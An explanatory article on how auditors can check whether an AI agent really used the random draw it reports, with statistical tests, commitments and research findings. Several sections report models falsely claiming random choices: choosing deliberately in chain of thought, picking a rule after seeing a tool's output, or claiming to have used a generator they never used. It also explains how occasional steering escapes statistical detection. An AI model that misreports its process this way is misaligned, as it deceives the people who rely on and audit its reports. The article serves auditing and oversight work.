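# Checking whether an AI agent used the random draw or procedure it reports

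## What an auditor has to establish

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as reading files or running code and then reports on them. Some tasks require the agent to choose at random, so that the choice is impartial and nobody can prepare for it. The agent returns the result with a mechanism report, which is a statement of how the result arose, such as "I picked at random". The recipient normally can't see the process, and the agent can write the same statement whatever the process was. An auditor is anyone who checks the report without having to trust the agent.

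Suppose a company has 40 expense claims, numbered 0 to 39, and asks an agent to pick 5 of them for inspection. The agent returns five numbers and reports that it chose them at random. An honest draw (one use of a random source to settle an outcome) gives each of the 658,008 possible sets of five the same chance. The set 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 is therefore as likely as any other, even though it looks rigged. An agent can also rig a set that looks ordinary. If a manager wants claim 17 left alone, for example, the agent can pick all five from the other 39 claims. An honest draw also omits claim 17 seven times out of eight, so its absence doesn't show that the agent rigged the choice.

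In one real case, the names selected could not show whether the draw was random. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, a blog post on the cryptography of fair selection, discusses the US tax service's choice of James Comey, a former FBI director, and his associate Andrew McCabe for a rare and intrusive audit. Selection was supposed to be random, with odds of roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 30,000. The post notes that President Trump disliked a lot of people, so there was a reasonably high chance that the audits would include some of them. The Treasury's inspector general for tax later concluded that the service had selected returns at random in 2017 and 2019, according to Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022). The inspectors based this conclusion on the selection process and its computer programs.

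*Accountable Algorithms*, a post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, describes the same difficulty at an airport that searches 5% of passengers at random. A passenger who is searched cannot tell whether officials chose them at random or because of a grudge. The post distinguishes transparency, where the public knows the procedure, from accountability, where the public can check that officials followed it in a particular case. This check does not help passengers predict who will be searched, because it comes afterwards. For the expense claims, the auditor has to establish how the agent got from the list of 40 to the five numbers.

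### Where the randomness comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. For each next token the model computes a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities and draws one entry. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

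where T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the odds. With two candidate tokens whose logits are 2 and 1, the leading one comes out 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches 0 the leading token always wins and chance drops out.

An agent without tools that writes down five claim numbers has used a random process in a sense, but the odds come from the model's training and nothing makes them equal. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) measured such odds in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They asked models for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, switched off the reasoning step, and read the probabilities of the first token. OLMo3-7B-Think, a small open model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69% and the digit 1 a probability of 0.02%. The base version, which had not yet been trained to reason, gave every digit a probability between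 5.7% and 13.6%. Changing the temperature within the usual range did not fix the samples in their tests.

The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, may not control how tokens are sampled. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells customers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature they set. In that case, the provider, the company that runs the underlying model on its own computers, controls the temperature instead.

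An agent that can run code can do better by calling a random number generator. Most of these are pseudorandom, meaning they compute a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. For example, a toy generator, far too crude for real use, multiplies the current number by 21, adds 7, and keeps the remainder after division by 40. Seed 12 produces 19, 6, 13, 0, 7, and seed 30 produces 37, 24, 31, 18, 25. Each run selects five claims, and anyone who has the rule and the seed can repeat it. But a person who is free to choose the seed can also work out the results beforehand and pick 30 to keep claim 19 out of the selection.

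Without the seed, the program code proves little. An LSE blog post on computerised lotteries points out that a reviewer can confirm that the software calls for a random selection, but the randomness often comes from temporary conditions such as the time of day or network activity. Nobody can recreate those conditions later to check whether the right ticket won.

The seed, or the choice itself, can also come from outside the agent's computer, for instance from dice, published lottery results or a randomness beacon (a public service that issues fresh random values at set times). Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models, though poor at producing random numbers, can convert a random seed they are given into a sample with the right odds. The conversion can fail when the arithmetic gets complicated.

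Methods for checking a draw also rely heavily on hash functions. A hash function turns an input of any length, such as a file with all 40 claims, into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit of one claim gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches, so if the hash is published on Monday, an auditor can check on Friday whether the list has changed. A hash hides its input only if there are too many possible inputs to try. Educated Guesswork gives the example of US social security numbers. There are only a billion, so an attacker who knows a person's name can hash it with every possible number and look for the match. Trying all 658,008 sets of five claims would take far less effort. A commitment, a published value that fixes a secret in advance without revealing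 it, prevents this by mixing an extra secret into the input.

### Five ways the report can be false

The agent may not have made a draw. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of weekend activities and asked them to pick one "completely at random". They found many cases where the model deliberately chose an option in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, but gave the user an answer that suggested pure chance. The agent in the expense example could do the same by reading the claims, choosing five that look dubious, and calling the choice random.

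The agent may also have made a draw that was biased. Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker gains nothing by studying the pattern. If the choice is uniform, such an attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini-3 Flash inspected one server so rarely that the attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time, and two other Gemini models would let the attacker succeed 99.9% of the time. An employee who learned which claim numbers an agent tends to skip would have the same advantage.

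Redrawing is harder to detect. The agent or the operator makes several draws and reports only the one that suits them. Each draw is random and the generator passes any test, but the reported result was chosen. Getting claim 17 into the sample takes eight draws on average, and getting one exact set of five takes about 658,000, which a computer can easily do. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists a similar practice, running varying numbers of completions and reporting them selectively, among the ways experimenters can skew a result.

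Even a single honest draw can give a biased result if someone changes the list of options or the rule for interpreting the draw. Betley and colleagues gave models a tool that returned the current time to the microsecond, which is random enough if the model decides beforehand what each reading will mean. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every response, but its picks still had a correlation of 0.53 with its own preferences, compared with 0.82 without tools. It often chose the rule only after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73 out of 100, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In one run, it took an even reading to mean the mountain. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, but the model used a different rule and picked the mountain again. A coin-flip tool cut GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14,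 perhaps because assigning heads to the first option is such an obvious convention that the model has little room to invent another rule.

An agent can manipulate the draw through the list as much as through the rule. If it sorts the claims by date before the draw and by amount afterwards, position 17 points to a different claim. Educated Guesswork therefore calls for publishing the ordered list, the generator and the method of obtaining the seed before anyone can know the seed. The post rules out even honest corrections after that point, because someone who had spotted an error could wait for the outcome before deciding whether to mention it.

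Finally, the draw may be sound but its result may not be followed. If the draw selects claim 17, the agent might report 18, or it might report 17 and nobody inspects that claim. Educated Guesswork acknowledges that its own scheme has this gap, since the tax service could skip the audit of a person the draw had selected, and only internal procedures would catch it.

### Steering, bias and mistaken self-description

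Finding a deviation does not reveal its cause. If claims from one department never come up in a hundred draws, the operator may have told the agent to spare them, or the model may have favoured them unprompted. Both count as deliberate steering if the outcome was the reason for the choice. The cause could also be a bias with no aim behind it, such as a habit of picking numbers near the middle of a range. The same uncertainty arises in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which looked only at answers that models described as random, in tests for social bias where they had to pick one of two options. Truly random answers would have landed on a given group about half the time. Most scores were above that, so the models leaned towards particular groups, but the scores cannot show whether a model had decided on the group or had tried to be random and failed.

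*Value Leakage* has the same limit despite using far more data. Over 10,000 pairings, GPT-5.5's picks without tools tracked its stated preferences (0.82) and, almost as closely, its estimates of what would be good for the user (0.80). Betley and colleagues think preference is the better explanation for most models, but they do not rule out that the picks reflect what the models think is good for the user.

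An agent may also be wrong about itself. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Flash, write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than that of a different model looking at the same sentence. Song and colleagues leave open the possibility that larger models could do better. Even a correct self-description may not come from self-examination. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself a transformer because its training taught it the phrase. "I picked at random" could also be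 a phrase learned in training.

An auditor needs more than a false report to accuse an agent of dishonesty. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time of reporting, in a situation that requires faithful communication. In the paper's example, a log records a failed software test while the agent reports that all tests passed. The log proves the report wrong, but without evidence of what the model judged, the paper leaves the honesty verdict "inconclusive". The model's written reasoning can supply that evidence only to the extent that it reflects what actually determined the answer, a property called faithfulness.

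### Whom the auditor trusts

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on whom the auditor distrusts. If the auditor distrusts only the agent, a log that the operator keeps out of the agent's reach is good evidence of whether the agent called a generator, how often, and what the generator returned. If the operator has an interest in the outcome, the same log is weak evidence, because the operator can edit it, or run the agent twenty times and hand over only one record. The auditor then needs something the operator could not have produced at will, such as a value fixed before the draw or one that came from outside. If the auditor distrusts the model provider, checking is harder still, because the provider controls the token sampling and could serve a different model from the one it names.

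Experiments give auditors some reason to suspect the operator as well as the agent. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, many of them built on a task in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. Of the participants who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest, compared with 12% to 16% of those who delegated the reporting to a machine and only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. GPT-4 also carried out fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task 93% of the time, against 42% for human agents. The models are old by now, so the 93% may not apply to newer ones. The finding about the people giving the instructions is more durable, and it means that an auditor who clears the agent still has to check the operator.

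More generally, how much an auditor must trust the company is an open problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI developers. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out materially significant deception. Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

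The records an auditor can access matter as much as which sources the auditor trusts. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how well a language model could detect when AI research systems had tried several methods and reported only the best. Given only the finished paper, the model caught 32% of these cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

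*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts access by what an investigator can obtain, because the same party may have more access in one case than in another. The first three rows below use its definitions, and the last is based on the company records that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see. An investigator who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, does not necessarily have the log of any particular run.

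| Access | What the auditor can obtain | Typical holder | For the expense claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and outwardly visible behaviour | A regulator or outside investigator | The list of 40, the five numbers and the agent's report |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, records of tool calls, configuration | A business that deploys another company's model | Whether the agent called a generator, how many times, and the seed if the log holds it |
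| White-box | Weights, training data and training settings | The model's owner | The odds the model itself gives to each claim number |
| Company records | Governance records and staff interviews | An auditor whom the company admits under agreed terms | Who set the rule, and whether anyone inspected the five claims |

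## Testing many reported choices against chance

An auditor who sees only the random choices an agent reports can still test them if there are many. An honest draw has known odds, so the auditor can work out what a long series of honest draws would look like and measure how far the reported series departs from it.

### The binomial and chi-square tests

For reports with two possible outcomes, such as coin flips, the auditor can use the binomial test. If the flips are independent and each lands heads with probability p, the probability of exactly k heads in n flips is

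P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose an agent reports 15 heads in 20 flips. The auditor sets p to 0.5 and adds up the probabilities of every result at least as far from an even split, which here means 15 or more heads, or 5 or fewer. The total, called the p-value, is 4.1%. The auditor rejects the claim of fairness if the p-value is below a significance level, usually 5%, chosen before looking at the data. The auditor would therefore reject the claim at 15 heads but not at 14, where the p-value is 11.5%. A company that tests 20 flips from an honest agent every week should still expect about two false alarms a year.

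The chi-square test handles more than two outcomes. For each outcome i, the auditor compares the observed count Oᵢ with the count Eᵢ that honest draws would produce on average, and computes

χ² = Σᵢ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

A larger chi-squared total means a worse fit. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran this test on exam questions. They had models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, with instructions to place the correct answer at A, B, C or D with equal probability. Each position should then hold about 250 correct answers. GPT-4o put 46.8% of the correct answers at B and 5.5% at D. Those two positions alone add 190 and 152 to the total. With four outcomes, a total above 7.8 fails the test at the 5% level.

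The chi-square test uses an approximation that requires an expected count of at least about five for most outcomes, so testing picks from 1 to 100 takes roughly 500 picks. For numbers on a continuous scale, researchers often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead. It compares the share of reported values below each point on the scale with the expected share, and measures the largest gap between them.

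### How many draws the auditor needs

A test can also miss a biased agent, and its power is the probability that it catches one. Power depends on the size of the bias and the number of draws. Over n flips, the share of heads varies around its true value p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). At the 5% level, a fair coin fails when its share of heads lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half. For 80% power, the biased coin's average share has to clear that limit by another 0.84 of its own standard deviations. Solving for n gives

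n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the fair probability and p₁ the biased one. With p₀ at 0.5, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| True share of heads | Flips needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,620 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 85% | 14 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of flips needed to detect it. The formula is an approximation and is least reliable for small samples. If a coin lands on one side 85% of the time, an exact binomial test with 14 flips detects the bias only 65% of the time, and it takes 15 flips to get above 80%.

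An auditor cannot tell from a single reported flip whether the agent used a fair coin, because a fair coin produces either result half the time. Even five heads in a row pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, with a p-value of 6.25%, so the auditor needs at least six flips. A single draw of five expense claims is no more informative than a single flip, because a random draw is equally likely to produce any set of five.

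Repeated draws can also help show whether a particular claim is being left out on purpose. Suppose the company draws 5 of 40 claims every week and the same manager always files claim 17. A random draw omits that claim with probability 7/8, so the chance that it is never drawn in 23 weeks is below 5%. This test works only if the auditor had a reason to watch claim 17 before seeing the results. In 23 random draws, an average of nearly two of the 40 positions will never come up, so an auditor who searches for a missing number afterwards will probably find one. To allow for that search, the auditor can divide the significance level by 40, which means a position must be missing for 51 weeks to count as significant.

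### What the tests find in language models

Models that choose without a tool often have biases so large that a few calls expose them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for uniform random picks in five formats, with 200 separate calls for each. It returned 42 in 78% of the picks from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of the picks from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of the coin flips. Two of its picks from 1 to 100 would match more than 60% of the time, compared with 1% for two uniform random picks.

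When Jang and colleagues told the model not to pick 42, its most frequent choice, it still favoured one number, picking 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers, including 73, 47 and 53.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and target shares, so 0 means a perfect match. OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, was already unreliable before assistant training, with an average distance of 0.24. The distance had risen to 0.44 by the end of that training.

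Zhao and colleagues ran a wider test of 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions, from a weighted coin to heavy-tailed curves. Each model produced 1,000 values per distribution in separate calls. Ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution, and the eleventh passed only the weighted coin. When the models wrote all 1,000 values in one response, the best model passed 40% of the distributions and the median model passed 7%. In a single response, the model's input includes the values it has already written, so it can compensate for those it has overused. An agent that makes one choice in each new session doesn't have its earlier choices as input, so it can't compensate in this way.

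Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) show in *UNPREDICTABENCH* that biased models can easily pass a statistical test when the sample is small. They wrote 448 problems that each ask for one random outcome, such as a draw from a named distribution, the output of a program or a shuffled list. They called each model up to 100 times per problem and compared its answers with 10,000 values from the true process. The threshold was lenient: a model failed only if the p-value was below 0.01%. With one answer per problem, every model passed every test.

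| Source of the answers | Problems passed with 2 answers each | With 20 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super, the best model | 94.9% | 77.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8% | 33.8% | 4.7% |
| Python's random number generator | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of the shuffling problems when tested with 100 answers. Abaskohi and colleagues had switched reasoning off for these runs, but switching it on for four open models raised their scores by at most 3.5 percentage points. Companies have since released newer models, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

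The results also do not apply to an agent that runs a random number generator. Python's generator passed every problem, so the frequencies of choices taken from its output show mainly that the generator works. The test is more useful for catching an agent that falsely claims to have used a generator. If 42 makes up 78% of its picks from 1 to 100, no working generator produced them, whatever the agent reports. Choices can be biased even when the agent really calls a tool, as the earlier experiments with a clock tool showed, because the model can pick the rule for turning the reading into a choice after seeing the reading.

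### A slot machine that responds to the story

A model's odds can also change with details that shouldn't matter. In their master's thesis, *Prompting Luck*, Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026) replaced the random number generator in a simple slot machine with gpt-oss:20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The machine had three reels numbered 1 to 10 and paid out when all three matched. A fair machine would pay out on 1% of spins, or about 20 times in the 2,000 spins they planned for most prompts. They asked the model for either one spin per call or a game of 50 spins in one response, and varied the story around the request.

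| Story in the prompt | Wins, one spin per call | Wins, 50 spins per response |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request for random numbers | 0 | 11 |
| A slot machine | 1 | 397 |
| A player who must stop when her credits run out | 1 | 1,029 |
| A player who often wins | 140 | 575 |
| A player who gets angry when she loses | 3 | 394 |
| A player whose late grandmother used to let her win | 312 | 574 |

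The prompts with credits produced fewer spins, 403 in separate calls and 1,796 in whole games, so 57% of the spins in whole games won. Too few wins are also evidence against chance, because a fair machine would go 2,000 spins without a win only about twice in a billion attempts.

An auditor who relies on frequencies can mistake a manipulated generator for a fairer one. In separate calls, 10 made up less than 2% of the model's numbers. When the prompt said that the player's lucky number was 10, the share rose to 15.9%. Because 10 had been underrepresented, this increase reduced the total variation distance from a fair generator, and the manipulated machine looked fairer than the others by that measure.

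Frequencies also don't show whether the order is random. In the 50-spin games, each number came up about as often as it should, with distances between 0.02 and 0.06. Bergqvist and colleagues then applied the runs test, which counts the unbroken stretches of numbers above or below the midpoint, 5.5. Too few stretches mean that similar numbers cluster, and too many mean that the series alternates more than expected by chance. Python's generator produced 3,039 stretches, well within the expected range. The games with credits produced 1,532, which is 31.5 standard deviations too few. Only one of the 19 prompts they tested this way passed. In one game, the model wrote 90 numbers in a row that each repeated the last one or went up by one, going back to 1 after 10, with sequences such as 1 1 1, 2 2 2, 3 3 3.

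The reels were not independent either. Without a story and in separate calls, the model returned 4 9 2 in 369 of 1,994 spins, while a fair machine would return it about twice. An auditor can detect dependence between reels with a chi-square test of independence. For each pair of values on two reels, the expected count is the number of times the first value appeared on its reel, multiplied by the number of times the second appeared on the other, divided by the total number of spins. By this formula, 4 on the first reel and 9 on the second should have appeared together about 233 times, but they did so 525 times.

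When the model was also told to ignore the context, the separate calls produced no wins, including those with the grandmother. The spins also became more repetitive, and the same few combinations were the most common throughout. In early trials the researchers also asked the model how it ensured randomness. It usually replied that it had used a random number generator, sometimes a cryptographically secure one, although it had used none. In those trials the model favoured the lucky number even more than in the others.

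### Testing for a link with a known attribute

Some draws give each outcome exactly once, so counting outcomes can't show whether they were fair. On 1 December 1969 the US Selective Service held a lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. Officials put 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, into a container and drew them one by one. The first date drawn received number 1, and men born on that date would be called up first. Each number from 1 to 366 went to exactly one birthday, which would have happened whether or not the lottery was fair.

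To find a bias, the auditor has to compare the lottery numbers with something else known about the birthdays, most obviously their place in the calendar. In a fair lottery, each month's numbers should average about 183.5. The January birthdays averaged 201 and the December ones 121.5. The correlation between the day of the year and the lottery number, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.226. In a fair lottery of this size, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√365, or 0.052, so the observed value is 4.3 standard deviations from zero. Chance produces a correlation that strong about once in 60,000 lotteries. The auditor can check this without a formula by shuffling the 366 numbers many times on a computer and counting how often a correlation at least as strong appears.

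The draft reached number 195 and so included 26 of the 31 December birthdays, compared with about 17 expected in a fair lottery. The usual explanation is that officials loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them too little, so the late months stayed near the top. The test detects the link between draft numbers and the calendar but cannot show whether poor mixing or a deliberate plan caused it.

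For the expense claims, the auditor could test whether selection is linked to a claim's amount, department or manager. As with claim 17, the auditor has to choose the attribute before looking at the selections. Testing twenty attributes at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average, even if the draws are random. The auditor is also limited to recorded attributes.

### Swapping the options

An auditor who can question the model can look for a preference more directly. The social-bias tests in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* gave models too little information to justify either option. In a simplified example, a school needs a maths teacher and the candidates are Mary and James. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping options A and B the second time. They then took the pairs in which both responses contained words suggesting a random choice and counted how often the model had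 picked the same candidate twice.

A model that chooses fairly and independently picks the same candidate in both orders in 50% of pairs. A score of 100% means it picks the same candidate whatever the order, so its choice depends on who the candidate is. A score of 0% means it always switches candidates, which happens when it always answers "A" or always answers "B". A model that picks James 70% of the time, regardless of position, picks the same candidate in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of pairs, so a score not far above 50% can come from a considerable lean. Even a score of 50% doesn't prove that the choices are random, because a model that keeps its candidate in half the questions and its letter in the other half would also get 50%.

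The researchers tested ten models on five sets of questions about gender, which gave 50 scores ranging from 29.3% to 100%. They treated anything from 45% to 55% as random, but 45 of the scores were above that range and the other five were below it. The 100% score came from Qwen3-30B-A3B on questions about which of two people had probably made a toxic statement.

The researchers identified claims of randomness by searching the responses for keywords. This is the study's weak point, because a response can contain a keyword without saying that the choice was random. The researchers call the strategy brittle, so they ran a follow-up in which the prompt explicitly told the model to give a random answer. In this follow-up they measured the parity gap, which is the percentage of answers favouring one group minus the percentage favouring the other. A gap of 0 means that the answers favoured both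 groups equally often.

The instruction made little difference to some models and a large difference to others. Llama 3.1 70B still had gaps of 28 to 92 points across the five sets of questions. For gpt-oss-120B, however, the gap fell from 65 points to 2.8 on one set about stereotypes and from 85 to 15.2 on the toxic statements. The newer Qwen models also came much closer to parity, with gaps between −5.2 and 25.7. The parity gap averages over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would also score 0. The follow-up therefore shows that a plain instruction can greatly reduce the preference for one group, but not that the remaining choices were random.

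### Producing randomness and using it

A biased series can arise because the model has the wrong odds, cannot produce the right ones, or did not attempt a random choice. Researchers have tried to separate these causes. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B. Over 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. Asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the descriptions had an average distance of 0.03 from the target, while every method of asking for one sample at a time had a distance of at least 0.43. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, the model's fixed answer changed from A to B, which shows that it wasn't ignoring the instruction.

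The same gap appears in games where predictable play is a disadvantage. In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each play 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors. Every model correctly stated that the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. The distance between their actual play and that strategy ranged from 0.11 to 0.67, where 0.67 means playing the same move in every game. Eleven models favoured rock regardless of the order in which the prompt listed the moves, but GPT-4.5 tended to choose whichever move beats the first one listed.

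Guo and colleagues then replaced the names of the moves with meaningless ten-letter strings, so that associations with the word "rock" could not affect the choices. The choices were still uneven, and many models favoured particular positions in the list. A tester who never varies the order could mistake this position bias for a preference for certain options. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

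*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) uses software to generate randomness instead of relying on the model to do it. Two models play a game in which each has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both choose an unused horse, and the faster one scores a point. The best strategy is to choose uniformly at random from the remaining horses. Before each choice, the software draws one of these horses at random and offers it to the model, which can randomise simply by accepting the offer or can ignore it and choose for itself.

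Yang compares two explanations of the choices with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed choices under one explanation divided by their probability under the other. Under the first, the model tries to randomise and usually takes the offered horse, but sometimes picks another. Under the second, it ignores the offer and matches it only by chance. With seven horses left, Yang's assumptions make the probability of a match 66% under the first explanation and 14% under the second. Each match therefore multiplies the odds in favour of randomising by 4.6, and each mismatch by 0.4. These figures depend on how often a randomising model would abandon the offer, which Yang estimated rather than measured.

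The weaker models among the five kept to fixed strategies, such as using the fastest horse early. The stronger ones accepted the random choices they were offered more often when the prompt explained that random play was best, and mostly against other strong opponents. Against weak opponents, they went back to exploiting the other player's habits. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so the differences between individual models are uncertain, but supplying good randomness clearly does not ensure that a model uses it. To check whether a model used the random choice it was offered, an auditor needs to see both that choice and the final one.

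### Private die rolls

Behavioural economists face a similar problem with people, and their standard solution is to keep the random event hidden. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. Reporting a 1 earned £0.50 and reporting a 6 earned £3, so participants could earn more by lying. Because the rolls were private, the researchers could not identify individual liars and judged honesty from the whole group's reports.

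Honest reports of a die roll average about 3.5, with each number making up about a sixth of them. The study had about 200 people in each group, so a group average above 3.74 would be significant at the 5% level. The excess of 6s also gives a rough estimate of how many people lied. If 30% of a group report a 6 and every liar reports a 6, then about 16% of those who rolled something else lied. The estimate changes if some liars report a less conspicuous 5, and it can't be used to identify which people lied.

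Leib and colleagues used this design to study advice. Some of the 1,817 participants first read a text, written by a person or a language model, that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Encouragement to lie increased dishonesty whether a person or a model had written it, and encouragement to be honest had no effect. Telling participants whether the advice came from a machine made no difference. The people who wrote the advice could earn a bonus that depended on whether one particular reader told the truth, which private rolls could not show. The researchers therefore had a few readers do a separate version in which the die appeared on a computer screen, so that they could compare each report with the roll.

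Köbis and colleagues built on the same task in their 2025 *Nature* paper, which found, as noted earlier, that people become far less honest when they delegate the report to a machine. If a company tests an agent's reported rolls against the odds of a fair die and finds too many sixes, it can't tell from the result alone whether the person's instructions or the machine caused the excess.

### Correct frequencies without chance

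An agent can match the expected frequencies without making any draws. Suppose it has to settle 100 disputes by coin flip. It could decide each one on its own view of the parties, then label the outcomes so that heads and tails come up 50 times each. The binomial test would not detect this, and neither would the runs test if the agent also made the order look random. A test against a known attribute would work only if the auditor guessed what the agent had based its decisions on and had data on it.

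Occasional steering is hard to detect because it changes the overall results very little. If an operator forces one flip in twenty to land heads and leaves the rest to chance, the expected share of heads rises only to 52.5%. An auditor would need about 3,140 flips for an 80% chance of detecting this. An operator who cares about a single dispute needs to force only one flip. That changes the number of heads by at most one, and the flip could have landed the same way by chance.

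## Fixing a choice in advance with a commitment

An auditor who can make arrangements beforehand can check a single choice, which statistical tests cannot do. The auditor can require the agent to fix the choice early, in a form that nobody can read yet and that the agent cannot change later. Even without this requirement, chat assistants often claim to have already fixed a choice. When asked to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, an assistant will usually reply that it has picked one, but in many systems no such number exists.

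### Why there may be no secret

A language model works from the text of the conversation each time it replies, but writing a number there would reveal it. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, looked at where else an assistant could keep the number. The model's weights are the same for every user and don't change during a chat. The hardware stores intermediate results to save time, but it computes them from the text, so they add no information.

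Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this limitation into an impossibility proof. They consider an agent that chooses its reply y using only the public conversation so far, H, and the latest question, x:

y ~ π(y | H, x)

Here π gives the probability of each possible reply. Suppose the conversation so far fits both 3 and 8, and the user asks whether the number is above 5. The agent must say no if the secret is 3 and yes if it is 8. But the secret doesn't appear in the formula, so the probability of a yes is the same in both cases and can't be right for both. An agent of this kind therefore can't guarantee answers that fit a fixed secret while the conversation still fits more than one number.

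The proof concerns secrets that can differ between conversations. An agent that always picks 7 can answer consistently without any memory, but its number is no longer secret from anyone who knows it does this.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models saw ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Every run had the same transcript up to that question, so the model was in the same state each time, and the differences arose only when the final answer was sampled. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, which shows they could keep to a choice that was in the text.

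The models' explanations had the same weakness. Once sampling had produced a choice, the models gave reasons that fitted it, although no reason had existed beforehand. An agent's explanation for picking a number can therefore be made up after the fact, just as the number can.

In an earlier experiment, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers for a guessing game. After each turn, they asked for the number in a separate copy of the conversation. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns on average, and at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's internal belief was drifting. Shkolnikov argues that there was no earlier choice to drift from, since each question adds new text and produces a fresh answer. In Shkolnikov's own version of the game, the changes almost disappeared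 once the prompt contained an actual choice.

### Testing with forked conversations

Baldelli and colleagues also tested whether agents could keep a secret in practice. Four open models hosted Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches and, in one, asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that also fitted the answers so far. The agent passed if it said yes only to the revealed word and had not leaked it earlier.

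| What the agent could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, rewritten after each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of 50 games that the agent passed. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from the conversation, never scored above 14%, because the secret was not in the conversation they recorded. Without private memory, GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words, while the 20B version tended to say no to all of them.

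The proof does not apply to agents with private memory, and the last two rows show how much difference such memory makes. But it did not always help. In a second task, where the agent played a patient with a hidden illness, GPT-OSS 120B reached 96% with private notes, while Qwen3 32B reached only 18% and often revealed the illness.

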